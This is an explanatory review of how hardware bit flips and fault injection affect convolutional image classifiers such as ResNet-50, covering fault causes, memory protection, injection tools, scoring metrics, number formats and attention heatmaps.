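# Bit flips and attention maps in convolutional image networks

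## Background: hardware faults, image networks and heatmaps

An image network uses millions of stored numbers to sort pictures into classes. A hardware fault can change any of those numbers, or any number computed from them, without stopping the program. In *Hardware Resilience Properties of Text-Guided Image Classifiers*, Wasim, Soboka and colleagues (2023) injected errors into a ResNet-50, a widely used fifty-layer network, and drew heatmaps of the image regions that contributed most to its answer. For one photograph, the heatmap highlighted an African hunting dog before the injection and the surrounding foliage afterwards. A later section examines this experiment.

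A bit flip is a change in a binary digit, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, caused by a hardware fault. The digit may be in memory or in the output of an arithmetic unit. Fault injection means causing or simulating a fault on purpose to observe its effect. Bit flips in networks and heatmaps of networks each have a large literature, but few experiments combine them, so much of the evidence about the combination comes from studies of only one.

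### What flips a bit

The textbook cause of a bit flip is a particle strike. Neutrons from cosmic rays, or alpha particles from radioactive isotopes, release electric charge in the silicon, and if enough of it collects at a memory cell, the stored bit changes. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub et al., 2021) also names electromagnetic leakage as a cause. Engineers call such a flip a soft error, meaning that the data are wrong but the hardware is undamaged. The next write to the cell stores a correct value.

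Arithmetic units are prone to a different kind of fault, timing errors. Signals in an adder or multiplier take time to settle before a clock pulse captures whatever value is on the wires. When the supply voltage sags (a "droop"), or when designers lower it to save power, transistors switch more slowly and the pulse can capture an unfinished result. The top bits of a sum are affected most, because a carry has to pass through the lower bits to reach them. *CREATE* (2026) reports this pattern for an array of 8-bit multipliers with 24-bit accumulators, where high-bit errors are frequent and large and low-bit errors stay within the ordinary range of the data. *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (2026) reports that timing errors in a single unit of the chip reduced a network's accuracy to 0%.

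Radiation, voltage and ageing were the main worries in the early 2010s. Since then, data-centre operators have found many chips with manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report about 5,000 such chips per million in Google's fleet over their lifetime, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. They estimate that about 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. Meta (2025), in *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable*, gives the same rate for silent corruption, one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for flips from soft errors. Meta gives no time period for either number, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large enough to allow for considerable error. Defective chips also err fairly often. Among machine-learning accelerators that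 Google already knew to be defective, the median was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one in about 1,100 hours.

It is hard to tell whether a chip failed because of ageing or a manufacturing defect. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the confirmed cases showed up in testing before deployment, while 40% surfaced around a year into service. They attribute the late failures to wear, in which long periods of heavy computation gradually alter the resistance of the circuits. Mitra and colleagues also see chips go bad in the field, but they attribute this to manufacturing defects that worsen early in a chip's life, well before ordinary ageing should set in. Both processes would produce late failures, so the date of failure can't show which one is responsible,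 and the sample of 23 devices is small.

People can also flip bits deliberately. In DRAM, the main memory of computers and graphics cards, repeatedly accessing one location can disturb the charge in others that no program has accessed. Mutlu (2026), in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance*, treats this as a threat to both reliability and security. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used this effect, called Rowhammer, on a graphics card with its error correction switched off. Flipping a single bit in a stored parameter cut the accuracy of each of five image networks, including ResNet-50, by 56% to 80%. These flips were in especially damaging positions, and most random flips do far less damage.

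A transient fault happens once, while a permanent fault stays in the circuit and can corrupt the same kind of calculation repeatedly. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a study of a six-layer network in which permanent faults caused more errors than transient ones. A transient flip can still have a lasting effect if it causes a weight fault, which is an error in a learned parameter, because the network uses the wrong value for every image until the program reloads it. An activation fault is a flip in an intermediate value and affects one inference, meaning one run of the network on one image. *AFarePart* (2025) traces weight faults to corrupted memory, noise in transmission or tampering, and activation faults to noisy connections, voltage dips and electromagnetic interference.

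Conversely, a permanent defect may show itself only now and then. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed their defective GPUs, and the share of replays with a wrong result ranged from all of them down to one in a hundred million. (Meta's engineers use "transient" for faults that are hard to reproduce, which is not the sense here.)

### What memory protection catches

The simplest protection is a parity bit, an extra bit added to each small group of bits and set so that the total number of 1s is even. A single flip makes the total odd, and the hardware raises an error. The hardware cannot repair the error because parity doesn't identify which bit flipped. It also cannot detect two flips in the same group, since they leave the total even.

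An error-correcting code, or ECC, stores several check bits, each covering a different, overlapping subset of the data. When one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it. The usual version corrects one flip and detects two. Three flips can produce the same pattern as a single flip somewhere else, and the hardware then changes a correct bit and passes on the corrupted data. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a stronger form of memory disturbance on four models of graphics card. They found 387 cases of two flips within the same 16 bytes, the unit that the code protects, and two cases of three flips. On one card, data was silently corrupted even with ECC switched on.

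ECC also takes up chip area and computing time, and Geissler and colleagues say designers typically reserve it for selected critical blocks of memory.

Neither scheme catches errors in arithmetic, because the hardware computes the check bits from whatever value arrives for storage. Suppose a faulty multiplier returns 96 instead of 32 for 4 × 8, an error of one bit. The memory stores 96 with check bits that match 96, so every later read passes the check. Consistent with this, ECC error counts on the defective GPUs at ByteDance were unrelated to the arithmetic errors.

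In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the logic of a data-centre GPU whose memory had ECC. About 25,000 runs ended in silent data corruption (SDC), a wrong result with no crash or error message, while about 28,000 hung or raised an error. The remaining faults did no harm. About half of the corrupted values had turned into zeros, and fewer than 40% of the ordinary bit flips involved a single bit. The usual assumption that one fault flips one bit is therefore a simplification, at least for permanent faults in GPUs.

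Researchers choose which faults to study largely based on what they assume about ECC. Wasim and colleagues and *CREATE* treat memory as protected, so their main experiments put errors into computed values. Geissler and colleagues also inject faults into weights, arguing that ECC is not always available and typically cannot correct several flips at once. Treating memory as protected suits a data-centre card with ECC switched on, but it fits low-power embedded chips less well because, as *AFarePart* notes, their error-correction circuitry is often reduced. No one has a way to protect arithmetic with as little overhead as ECC. Running the whole calculation twice and comparing the results can catch errors, but it doubles the computation.

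### The parts of a convolutional network

A convolutional network passes an image through a chain of layers. Its basic tool is the filter, a small grid of learned numbers called weights, often 3 by 3. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a grid called a feature map, or channel. High values mark the places where the image matches a pattern the filter learned in training, perhaps an edge or a patch of fur. Each layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps, and the next layer's filters run over all of them.

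Nearly all the computation is therefore multiplication and addition. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues describe the specialised chips for this work as arrays of identical units. Each unit multiplies values and adds the result to a running total. Because a chip reuses each unit for many values, one faulty unit can corrupt a whole set of feature maps.

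The network then passes each sum through an activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The result, called an activation, becomes input to the next layer. Pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest or the average value of each block. In a ResNet-50 with the standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer produces 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, and average pooling reduces each one to a single number. A final layer of weights combines those 2,048 numbers into one score for each class. ImageNet, the photograph collection that most of these experiments use, has 1,000 classes.

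Softmax turns the class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of class i, and the sum runs over all classes. For three classes with scores of 5, 3 and 1, softmax gives 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

### What an attention map shows

The last feature maps roughly preserve position, so the top left cell of the 7-by-7 grid corresponds to the top left of the photograph. Attention map methods therefore weight each feature map by its importance for one class score, add the weighted maps together and stretch the sum over the image as a heatmap. Grad-CAM takes the weight from the average gradient, which measures how strongly the score reacts to small changes in the feature map. Ablation-CAM, which was used for the hunting-dog pictures, removes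 each feature map in turn and bases its weight on how far the score falls.

"Attention" is a loose word for what these heatmaps show. A convolutional network applies the same filters to every part of the picture, with no step that selects where to look. The heatmap comes from a separate calculation and shows which regions contributed to a particular class score, according to a particular method. Another method may highlight other regions for the same network and photograph. The word also invites confusion with transformers, a different family of networks, whose attention weights are internal values used to produce the answer, whereas the attention maps discussed here are not used to produce it.

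Wasim and colleagues refer to a model's "focus" in the same loose way. When the focus moves from the dog to the foliage, the heatmap method is attributing more of the score to feature maps with high values over the foliage.

### Three questions about a faulty network

When a fault-free network and a faulty one process the same photograph, their internal values, answers and heatmaps may each differ. These three differences are easy to confuse, and an experiment that tests for one may not show whether the others occurred.

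A successful injection always changes some value, but it rarely changes the network's answer. In the results that Li and colleagues collected, about 0.25% of the errors injected into a ResNet-50 running on 8-bit integers reached the output. For the other classifiers in their table, the share was between 0.1% and 1.6%, though the experiments used different fault models and number formats.

The map can shift while the top class keeps its lead, or stay on the dog while the answer changes, for example to another animal with a similar coat. The only certainty is that if every stored and computed value is the same, the answer and the map must be too. Checking this takes care, because GPU software may add numbers in a different order from run to run, which can produce tiny differences even on healthy hardware. Zheng and colleagues had to fix the order of operations before repeated runs agreed bit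 for bit.

Anyone who only wants to know how often faults lead to wrong answers can check whether two labels match. Comparing two maps takes more computation, and someone has to decide how large a difference counts.

One reason to look at the heatmap is that comparing labels is crude. If 399 faults in 400 leave the label unchanged, the comparison treats a fault that nearly changed it the same as one that had no effect. This isn't a strong argument for heatmaps in particular, because the class scores already give a graded measure. Wasim and colleagues use the gap between the two highest-ranked classes (Top2Diff) for this purpose, without a heatmap.

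A heatmap adds information about location, which the scores lack. For example, two faults might lower the score for "dog" by the same amount but produce different maps, because one weakens the response to the animal and the other creates huge values over the leaves. Location may also bear on how dangerous an error is. Geissler and colleagues point out that similar classes share high-level features, such as the upright outline that a pedestrian and a cyclist have but a car or a truck does not. A faulty network whose map still highlights the right object might therefore tend to make milder mistakes, confusing similar classes, but this is a guess that needs its own experiment.

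Internal values may also give early warning of hardware faults. On ByteDance's defective GPUs, they went wrong well before the problem was visible in the training loss, the overall measure of error. Those GPUs were training language models and nobody drew heatmaps, so the result is only suggestive for image networks.

A network's answer is easy to check only in a laboratory, where it can be compared with the fault-free answer. A moving car has no such reference. Healthy networks sometimes rely on the background, so a heatmap that highlights roadside bushes might look suspicious but is not by itself evidence of a fault.

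## Choosing the faults to inject and scoring the outcome

A fault-injection experiment starts with a normal run of the network, called the golden run. The experimenter then introduces a fault, runs the same images again, compares the outputs with the golden ones, removes the fault and goes on to the next. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, use this loop for faults in weights, and most studies follow roughly the same steps. Studies differ in which faults they inject, at what level of the machine, how many times, and what they count as a failure. Any of these choices can change the measured failure rate severalfold.

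### Four decisions about the fault

A weight fault represents corrupted memory, where errors can build up because programs read the weights but don't rewrite them while the network is in use. An activation fault represents an error in the arithmetic or in a buffer that held the value briefly. Wasim and colleagues injected 4,096 flips into the activations of each layer, but for the hunting-dog heatmaps they injected 2,000 errors into the weights. The heatmaps and the reliability figures therefore come from different kinds of fault.

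Some number formats offer a third target, an exponent shared by a whole block of values to save space. The exponent is the part of a number that sets its scale. In *GoldenEye*, Mahmoud, Tambe and colleagues flipped bits in these shared exponents as well as in ordinary values. A flip in a shared exponent rescales every value in the block, and it did much more damage than a flip in an ordinary value.

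Most experiments flip one bit per run. This is reasonable for natural radiation, because two strikes during one inference are very unlikely. To model a memory that has accumulated errors, or a chip running at very low voltage, researchers inject many flips and set a bit error rate (BER), the number of flipped bits divided by the total number of bits. *UniCASE* (2026) uses rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ for 32-bit weights. A ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters, or 819 million bits, so these rates would mean roughly 8 to 819 flips. The 2,000 errors behind the hunting-dog picture would be a BER of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ if each was one flip. In some experiments, *UniCASE* also makes 2% of the faults double flips and 1% triple flips in adjacent bits, to represent a particle that upsets neighbouring cells.

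Injection rates from different papers are not always comparable. *NPU-Aware Fault Injection and Statistical Sensitivity Analysis for CNN Reliability Evaluation* (2026) defines its rate as the share of values, rather than bits, that receive a fault. With 8-bit values and one flipped bit per faulty value, its rate of 0.001 means that 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ of the bits are flipped, more than a hundred times the top rate in *UniCASE*.

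Ruospo and colleagues object that many flips can combine in a practically infinite number of ways, and that no statistical rule determines which subset to test. This seems too strong for independent random flips, because the error rate defines the distribution to sample from. The objection is stronger for the clustered patterns that one real fault can leave, because nobody knows how often each pattern occurs.

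Faults injected at random positions simulate accidents, while faults at chosen positions simulate an attack, as in the Rowhammer experiments, or probe the network. In *PyTorchFI*, for instance, Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues wrote the value 10,000 into an unimportant feature map and then into an important one, and compared the heatmaps. Such an experiment can show how bad a fault could be, but not how often such faults happen.

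Studies that inject random flips need to define how the flips are distributed. The main experiment of Wasim and colleagues used equal numbers of flips in each layer, which gives a good measurement of every layer, but accidental flips aren't divided equally among layers. In the small digit-reading network that Ruospo and colleagues tested, the first layer holds 2,400 of about 3.3 million weights. If flips were scattered over the whole weight memory, fewer than one in a thousand would land in that layer, yet a plain average over the layers would give it a quarter of the influence.

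An injected fault can be transient or permanent. For a transient fault, the experimenter changes a value once. The standard model of a permanent fault is the stuck-at fault, which holds a bit at 0 or 1 whatever the program writes there. In a stored weight, one of these two faults matches the existing bit and changes nothing, and the other has the same effect as a lasting bit flip. Half of all stuck-at faults in weights are therefore harmless, so a 5% failure rate for stuck-at faults corresponds to a 10% failure rate for bit flips.

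A stuck bit is more serious in arithmetic circuits, because it can corrupt thousands of calculations within one inference. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) imitates intermittent faults, which come and go, with an injector that targets a particular instruction on a particular part of the GPU and that the training program can switch on and off.

### From network software to particle beams

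Faults are easiest to inject in the software that runs the network. PyTorch, a widely used framework, lets users attach a function called a hook to any layer. PyTorchFI uses hooks to overwrite activations just after a layer computes them, and it changes weights by editing the stored numbers before the run. Mahmoud and colleagues found that PyTorchFI added less than 10 milliseconds per inference, which let them run more than 107 million injections across six networks with 8-bit activations. Slightly under 1% of the flips changed the top class. GoldenEye builds on PyTorchFI and emulates number formats that the processor does not support, which makes a run up to five times slower for some formats.

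Neither tool can inject a fault into a processor register, one of the small storage locations that hold values during a calculation. A user can imitate such a fault by corrupting several activations together, but must already know which ones the fault would damage.

NVBitFI works one level down, altering the results of individual machine instructions while the network runs on a real Nvidia GPU, including those in libraries whose source code the user doesn't have. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022) lists NVBitFI's four transient faults: flipping one bit, flipping two adjacent bits, substituting a random value, and substituting zero. The tool's built-in permanent fault is cruder and applies a random flip to the result of every instruction of one type. The corrupted result may be a memory address, so an injection at this level can crash the program.

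Faults can also be injected below the instruction level, in the circuits. Chip designers describe a circuit as registers with logic between them (the register-transfer level, or RTL), and a simulator can flip a bit in any register in any clock cycle. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) picks a random register bit and a random clock cycle for each inference, but uses small networks to keep the running time manageable. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate that simulating one of their matrix-multiplication experiments this way would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years.

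*ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that computing time by simulating the circuit only where the fault occurs. It injects faults into a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass data to their neighbours. The network runs in PyTorch until it reaches the chosen layer. The tool then sends one small block of the layer's multiplication to a simulated array, injects the fault there and returns the result to PyTorch. Across ten networks, this took on average 6% longer than injection in software alone. The paper compares the method with whole-chip simulation only on the first layer of a ResNet-50, where it was on average 569 times faster. With an array of 8 by 8 units, the time fell from 76 minutes to 6 seconds.

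They also ran the same number of injections in software alone. In ResNet-50, 0.97% of the software faults changed the answer, compared with 0.34% of the circuit faults. Averaged over all ten networks, software injection overestimated the rate by a factor of 5.3. Two vision transformers account for much of that gap. For the eight convolutional networks, the averages are about 1.36% and 0.47%, a ratio of 2.9. Some circuit faults disappear before they reach the network's values, for example when the array multiplies a corrupted weight by a zero activation. Others spread in ways that a software flip doesn't reproduce. For example, a wrong control signal in one unit can corrupt the rest of its column.

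ENFOR-SA simulates only the array, without the surrounding memory and control circuits. Its developers checked it against another circuit simulator, not a physical chip.

A particle beam reaches everything on the chip. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues put working GPUs in beams of about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per hour at sea level. The runs were equivalent to more than 380,000 years of ordinary operation. The experimenters kept errors below one per thousand runs so that two strikes in the same run would be rare. They needed an accelerator and equipment to restart frozen computers. They saw only the final output, so they could not tell where a fault had begun. Electromagnetic pulses can also disturb a real chip, and the equipment fits on a laboratory bench. As with a beam, the experimenter has limited control over which bits change.

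| Level | What the experimenter can corrupt | Speed | Equipment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network software | Weights and activations | Close to a normal run | Any computer that runs the network | Leaves out how the hardware hides or spreads faults |
| Processor instructions | Results of instructions | Runs on the real chip, with some overhead | The GPU itself | Cannot directly reach schedulers and some buffers |
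| Simulated circuit | Any register in the simulated part | Very slow for a whole chip, fast for one block | The circuit design and a simulator | Needs a design that manufacturers often keep secret |
| Beam or pulse | The physical chip | Real time, but with costly preparation | Accelerator or pulse generator | Hides the origin of the error |

To test how well instruction-level faults match the beam results, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected 2,000 faults of each type into YOLOv3, a network that locates and labels objects. They extended NVBitFI to corrupt a result in all 32 threads of a "warp", a group that the GPU runs in step, because one scheduler fault can affect the whole group. A mixture of four fault types gave a share of serious errors close to the beam's. That share was 8.66 times the share from single flips alone with 32-bit numbers, and 3.53 times with 16-bit numbers. The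 injections used video frames that had already produced serious errors in the beam, which makes the match less impressive but doesn't undermine the comparison between the mixture and single flips.

### When the ranking of protections changes

In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) asked whether the level of abstraction at which faults are injected affects which protection technique works best. They used a LeNet-5 trained on handwritten digits, and a MobileNetV2 and a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tested each network unprotected and with each of three techniques that limit how large an activation can become. Swap ReLU6 replaces ReLU with a version capped at 6, Ranger restricts values to a valid range, and Adaptive Clipper combines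 limits with further training.

For the instruction-level tests, the team adapted NVBitFI to inject permanent stuck-at faults, with 10,496 runs for registers and 1,536 for functional units, the circuits that do the arithmetic. They counted how often each stuck bit changed a value and converted the count into a bit error rate. They then used PyTorchFI to flip bits in weights and activations at comparable rates. The instruction-level tests took about 96 hours on one desktop GPU and the PyTorchFI tests took about 3 hours on a six-node cluster, so the gap in time is partly due to the different hardware.

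The table gives their accuracy figures for the highest error rates, around 10⁻⁵.

| Network and fault location | Unprotected | Adaptive Clipper | Swap ReLU6 | Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, activations (software) | 73.99% | 75.96% | 70.97% | 80.37% |
| ResNet18, weights (software) | 30.66% | 41.26% | 30.64% | 43.92% |
| ResNet18, functional units (instructions) | 67.27% | 50.35% | 71.70% | 42.53% |
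| MobileNetV2, activations (software) | 67.36% | 51.28% | 58.66% | 68.08% |
| MobileNetV2, weights (software) | 66.56% | 72.45% | 81.63% | 69.37% |
| MobileNetV2, functional units (instructions) | 34.32% | 49.11% | 60.63% | 68.47% |

The change in ranking is clearest for ResNet18, where Ranger comes first in both software tests but last in the instruction-level test, almost 25 percentage points worse than no protection. For MobileNetV2, Swap ReLU6 does best against weight faults, while Ranger does best against both activation faults injected in software and faults in the functional units. Part of the change in ranking for that network therefore seems to come from where the fault is rather than from the level of injection.

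The instruction-level tests caused crashes, in up to 47.5% of register faults on MobileNetV2, while the software tests caused none. Up to 31% of instruction-level injections changed the network's answer, compared with at most 10% of software injections.

Some errors in the paper make individual rankings hard to rely on. According to its results section, Adaptive Clipper reduced changed answers most on MobileNetV2 at the instruction level and Swap ReLU6 did so in software, but its conclusion reverses the two. The accuracy table also appears to repeat some of ResNet18's fault-free figures in the MobileNetV2 row. Whether the results section or the conclusion is correct, the ranking still depends on the level at which faults are injected. This finding applies to permanent faults on one GPU, and transient flips might behave differently.

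Software injection overestimated failures in the study by Tonetto and colleagues, but underestimated them according to Esposito and colleagues and the beam experiments. Two separate effects could explain this difference. Many hardware faults vanish before they change any value in the network, whereas a software experiment starts with a value that is already wrong. But a hardware fault that does survive often corrupts many values at once, which a single software flip doesn't reproduce. The balance between these effects will depend on the chip and the type of fault, so no single correction factor can convert a software result into a hardware one.

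A software-only study can still show how a network responds to a specified disturbance, but its ranking of protection techniques is provisional until someone repeats the study closer to the hardware. This applies to the comparison by Wasim and colleagues, who used PyTorchFI to test their more robust training method.

### How many injections are enough

Testing every possible fault is rarely practical. According to Tonetto and colleagues, even the small ResNet-20 would need more than 17 million simulations. Researchers therefore test a random sample, and Ruospo and colleagues give the standard formula for its size:

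n = N / [1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p))]

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, and p is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. The value of t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95% and 2.576 for 99%. If p is unknown, researchers use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. The required sample grows little once N is large. For a 1-point margin at 95% confidence, a layer with 153,600 possible faults needs 9,039 injections, and one with 205 million needs 9,604.

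When N is very large, the formula simplifies and can be turned around to give the margin:

e = t × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 4,096 injections, half of which cause failure, the margin of error at 99% confidence is 2.576 × 0.5 / √4,096 = 0.0201, or about 2 percentage points. The margin shrinks when failures are rare, because p × (1 − p) shrinks and the failure count varies less from one sample to the next.

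| True failure rate | Expected failures in 4,096 injections | Margin at 99% confidence | Margin relative to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,048 | 2.0 points | 4% |
| 10% | 410 | 1.2 points | 12% |
| 1% | 41 | 0.40 points | 40% |
| 0.3% | 12 | 0.22 points | 73% |

As the last column shows, the margin at a rate of 0.3% is almost three-quarters of the rate itself, so two networks whose true rates differ by half could easily be ranked in the wrong order. The formula is also unreliable when failures are very few. With no failures, it would give a margin of zero, although a true rate of 0.11% would produce a sample of 4,096 with no failures about once in a hundred attempts.

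Wasim and colleagues report a margin of error below 0.23% at 99% confidence for their 4,096 injections per layer. That is consistent with a failure rate of about 0.3%, or with a calculation that pools many layers, but not with a single layer in which half the faults cause failure.

The choice of images is a separate source of uncertainty. Ruospo and colleagues used only 37 images for the digit network and seven for an object detector, to leave more time for injections. One of the seven, a crowded picture of horses, produced noticeably more failures than the others. Results can therefore be very uncertain across images even when the margin of error across faults is narrow.

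### Scoring the outcome

A fault is masked if the output is the same as in the golden run. If the output differs and nothing raises an alarm, the result is a silent data corruption (SDC). Researchers usually divide SDCs into tolerable ones, where some scores change but the answer doesn't, and critical ones, where the answer changes. A crash or hang is a detected unrecoverable error, since the user knows something went wrong.

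Floating-point arithmetic can also produce NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result such as infinity minus infinity. If the program checks for NaN and raises an error, the fault counts as detected. Without that check, the network may still return a class, and the fault then counts as an SDC.

The boundaries differ between papers. Suppose a fault lowers the network's confidence in "dog" from 90% to 80%. Esposito and colleagues would call this safe because the answer is still "dog". Ruospo and colleagues would call it unsafe because they allow the top score to move by no more than 5%. Papers also differ in how they treat images that the healthy network gets wrong. Tonetto and colleagues count every change from the golden answer as critical, even one that corrects a mistake. PyTorchFI's developers tested classifiers only on images that the healthy network classified correctly.

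The change in cross-entropy loss is a finer score than a count of changed answers. Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. In the definition that Mahmoud and colleagues use for GoldenEye, the score is the average absolute difference between the faulty and fault-free losses:

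ΔLoss = average of |L(faulty) − L(fault-free)|

In the earlier example, three classes have scores of 5, 3 and 1. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.143, because that class has a probability of 86.7%. A fault that lowers the 5 to a 4 reduces the probability to 70.5% and raises the loss to 0.349. The fault doesn't change the answer, so it adds nothing to a count of wrong answers, but it raises the loss by 0.206. Nearly every unmasked fault changes the loss in this way, so the average change in loss becomes stable after fewer injections than the rate of wrong answers does. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two measures led to the same final result.

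The faster score has its own problems. Loss has no upper limit, so a few extreme faults can dominate the average. Because the score uses an absolute value, it also counts improvements as damage. And a ratio of losses can differ from a ratio of failures. Wasim and colleagues report that their training method, which uses text descriptions of the classes, improved ResNet-50's reliability by a factor of 2.96 on this measure, but the network wouldn't necessarily give a third as many wrong answers.

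Top2Diff, the gap between the top two classes, falls from 75.0 to 44.6 percentage points in the same example. Wasim and colleagues measure it on fault-free networks to indicate how large a fault's effect would have to be to change the answer. Calculating it doesn't require the correct label, so it can mislead after a fault, when a network may assign very high confidence to a wrong class.

The width of the gap is also a poor guide to how strongly faults affect a network. The text-based training widened the gap by 1.62 points in VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and by 5.36 points in MobileNetV2. Yet reliability, measured by the change in loss, improved by a factor of 9.6 in VGG-16 and only 2.4 in MobileNetV2. Most of the improvement probably has another cause, perhaps the smaller activations that Wasim and colleagues also found in the final layer.

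## How one flipped bit travels through the network

The damage from a bit flip depends first on what the bit stands for. Take a weight of 0.05 in 32-bit floating point (FP32). One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold an exponent e, and 23 bits hold the mantissa m, the digits after the point. Together they give the value

(−1)^sign × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

A weight of 0.05 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so its exponent field holds 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the top bit of that field adds 128 to the exponent and changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Flipping the top mantissa bit, which is worth one half, changes 1.6 to 1.1 and the weight to about 0.034.

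An 8-bit integer format (INT8) stores a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a fixed step, called the scale. With a step of 0.01, the weight is stored as 5, or 00000101. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it gives −123, which represents −1.23. The table also covers other bits and two 16-bit formats: FP16, which has five exponent bits, and BF16, which has eight, like FP32.

| Format | Flipped bit | 0.05 becomes |
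|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| FP32 | Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| FP32 | Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.8 |
| FP32 | Top mantissa bit | 0.034 |
| FP32 | Sign bit | −0.05 |
| BF16 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| FP16 | Top exponent bit | about 3,280 |
| INT8, step 0.01 | Top bit | −1.23 |
| INT8, step 0.01 | Second bit | 0.69 |
| INT8, step 0.01 | Lowest bit | 0.04 |

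For this weight, only one of the 32 bits in FP32 is dangerous. The next worst flip produces a value of 0.8, which is within the normal range of weights.

Flipping a bit in an integer adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whereas flipping an exponent bit in a floating-point number multiplies or divides it. According to *RangeGuard* (2026), a mantissa flip in BF16 changes a number by at most half its size, while the effect of an exponent flip grows double-exponentially with the position of the bit. The difference matters because a convolution adds up many products, 576 for a 3-by-3 filter over 64 channels. If an INT8 flip changes one weight by about 1.28, the other 575 products keep most of their influence on the sum. But FP32 keeps only about seven significant digits, so if one product is 10³⁷, adding the other 575 doesn't change the sum.

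### Range matters more than width

It would be natural to conclude that fewer bits are safer. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the expected squared error for several formats and say that lower precision is consistently better. For B-bit integers in which each bit flips with a small probability p, the main term for a weighted sum with inputs x is

p × (1 − p) × (4ᴮ − 1) / 3 × Σ xᵢ²

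Measured in integer steps, the squared error from a flipped bit grows quickly with the number of bits, B. In practice, designers usually use extra bits to make the steps finer over the same range, so the squared step size shrinks as fast as 4ᴮ grows, and the two effects cancel.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, reach the same result by a different method. A random flip in an INT8 number with range ±R changes it by a root mean square of about R/√6, or 0.52 for the weight above. With 16 bits, the typical change falls to R/√12, but the same bit error rate produces twice as many flips. In their simulations of VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the output error was about the same for both widths and rose almost in proportion to R. They also found that accuracy without faults stayed steady across a wide span of R values, so designers may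 be able to narrow the range and gain some protection against flips without losing accuracy.

The scale is a weak point because a whole layer often shares one. Bacellar and colleagues show that a flip in the scale rescales every weight in that layer, as happened with the shared exponents in GoldenEye. Such a flip is rare. A layer with 36,864 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset has about 295,000 bits, and only about one in 7,400 belongs to the scale or offset.

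### Which bits change the answer

In a 2017 study, Li and colleagues injected 3,000 single-bit flips into each component of a simulated accelerator, using four image networks and six number formats. Flips in high exponent bits were likely to change the network's answer, but flips in mantissa and sign bits were not. Flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0. The NiN network gave a different answer after 1.62% of faults in FP32 and 0.28% in FP16. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the rates were 0.38% and 0.32%, so FP16's narrower exponent doesn't always help much.

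The article's largest contrast was between two 32-bit formats, one of which had 260 times the failure rate of the other. Both are fixed-point, with 21 and 5 bits before the binary point, according to the article's list of tested formats, although its introduction describes them as floating-point with 21 and 5 exponent bits. The top magnitude bit is worth about a million in the 21-bit case and 16 in the 5-bit case. Since both formats use 32 bits, the difference in failure rate comes from the range of values they can represent.

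In 2021, Geissler and colleagues measured the role of the top exponent bit. They flipped one bit per image, which could be any of the 32 bits in an FP32 value, and did ten runs of 10,000 flips each.

| Network | Answers changed by weight faults | Share due to top exponent bit | Answers changed by activation faults | Share due to top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 99.8% | 1.3% | 96.1% |
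| VGG-16 | 2.4% | 99.7% | 1.6% | 39.7% |
| AlexNet | 2.2% | 99.5% | 1.3% | 24.5% |

No mantissa flip changed a network's answer. Weights cluster around zero, and any number between -2 and 2 has 0 as its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit makes the number enormous. The next three exponent bits are almost always 1 in these networks, so flipping one of them makes the weight smaller.

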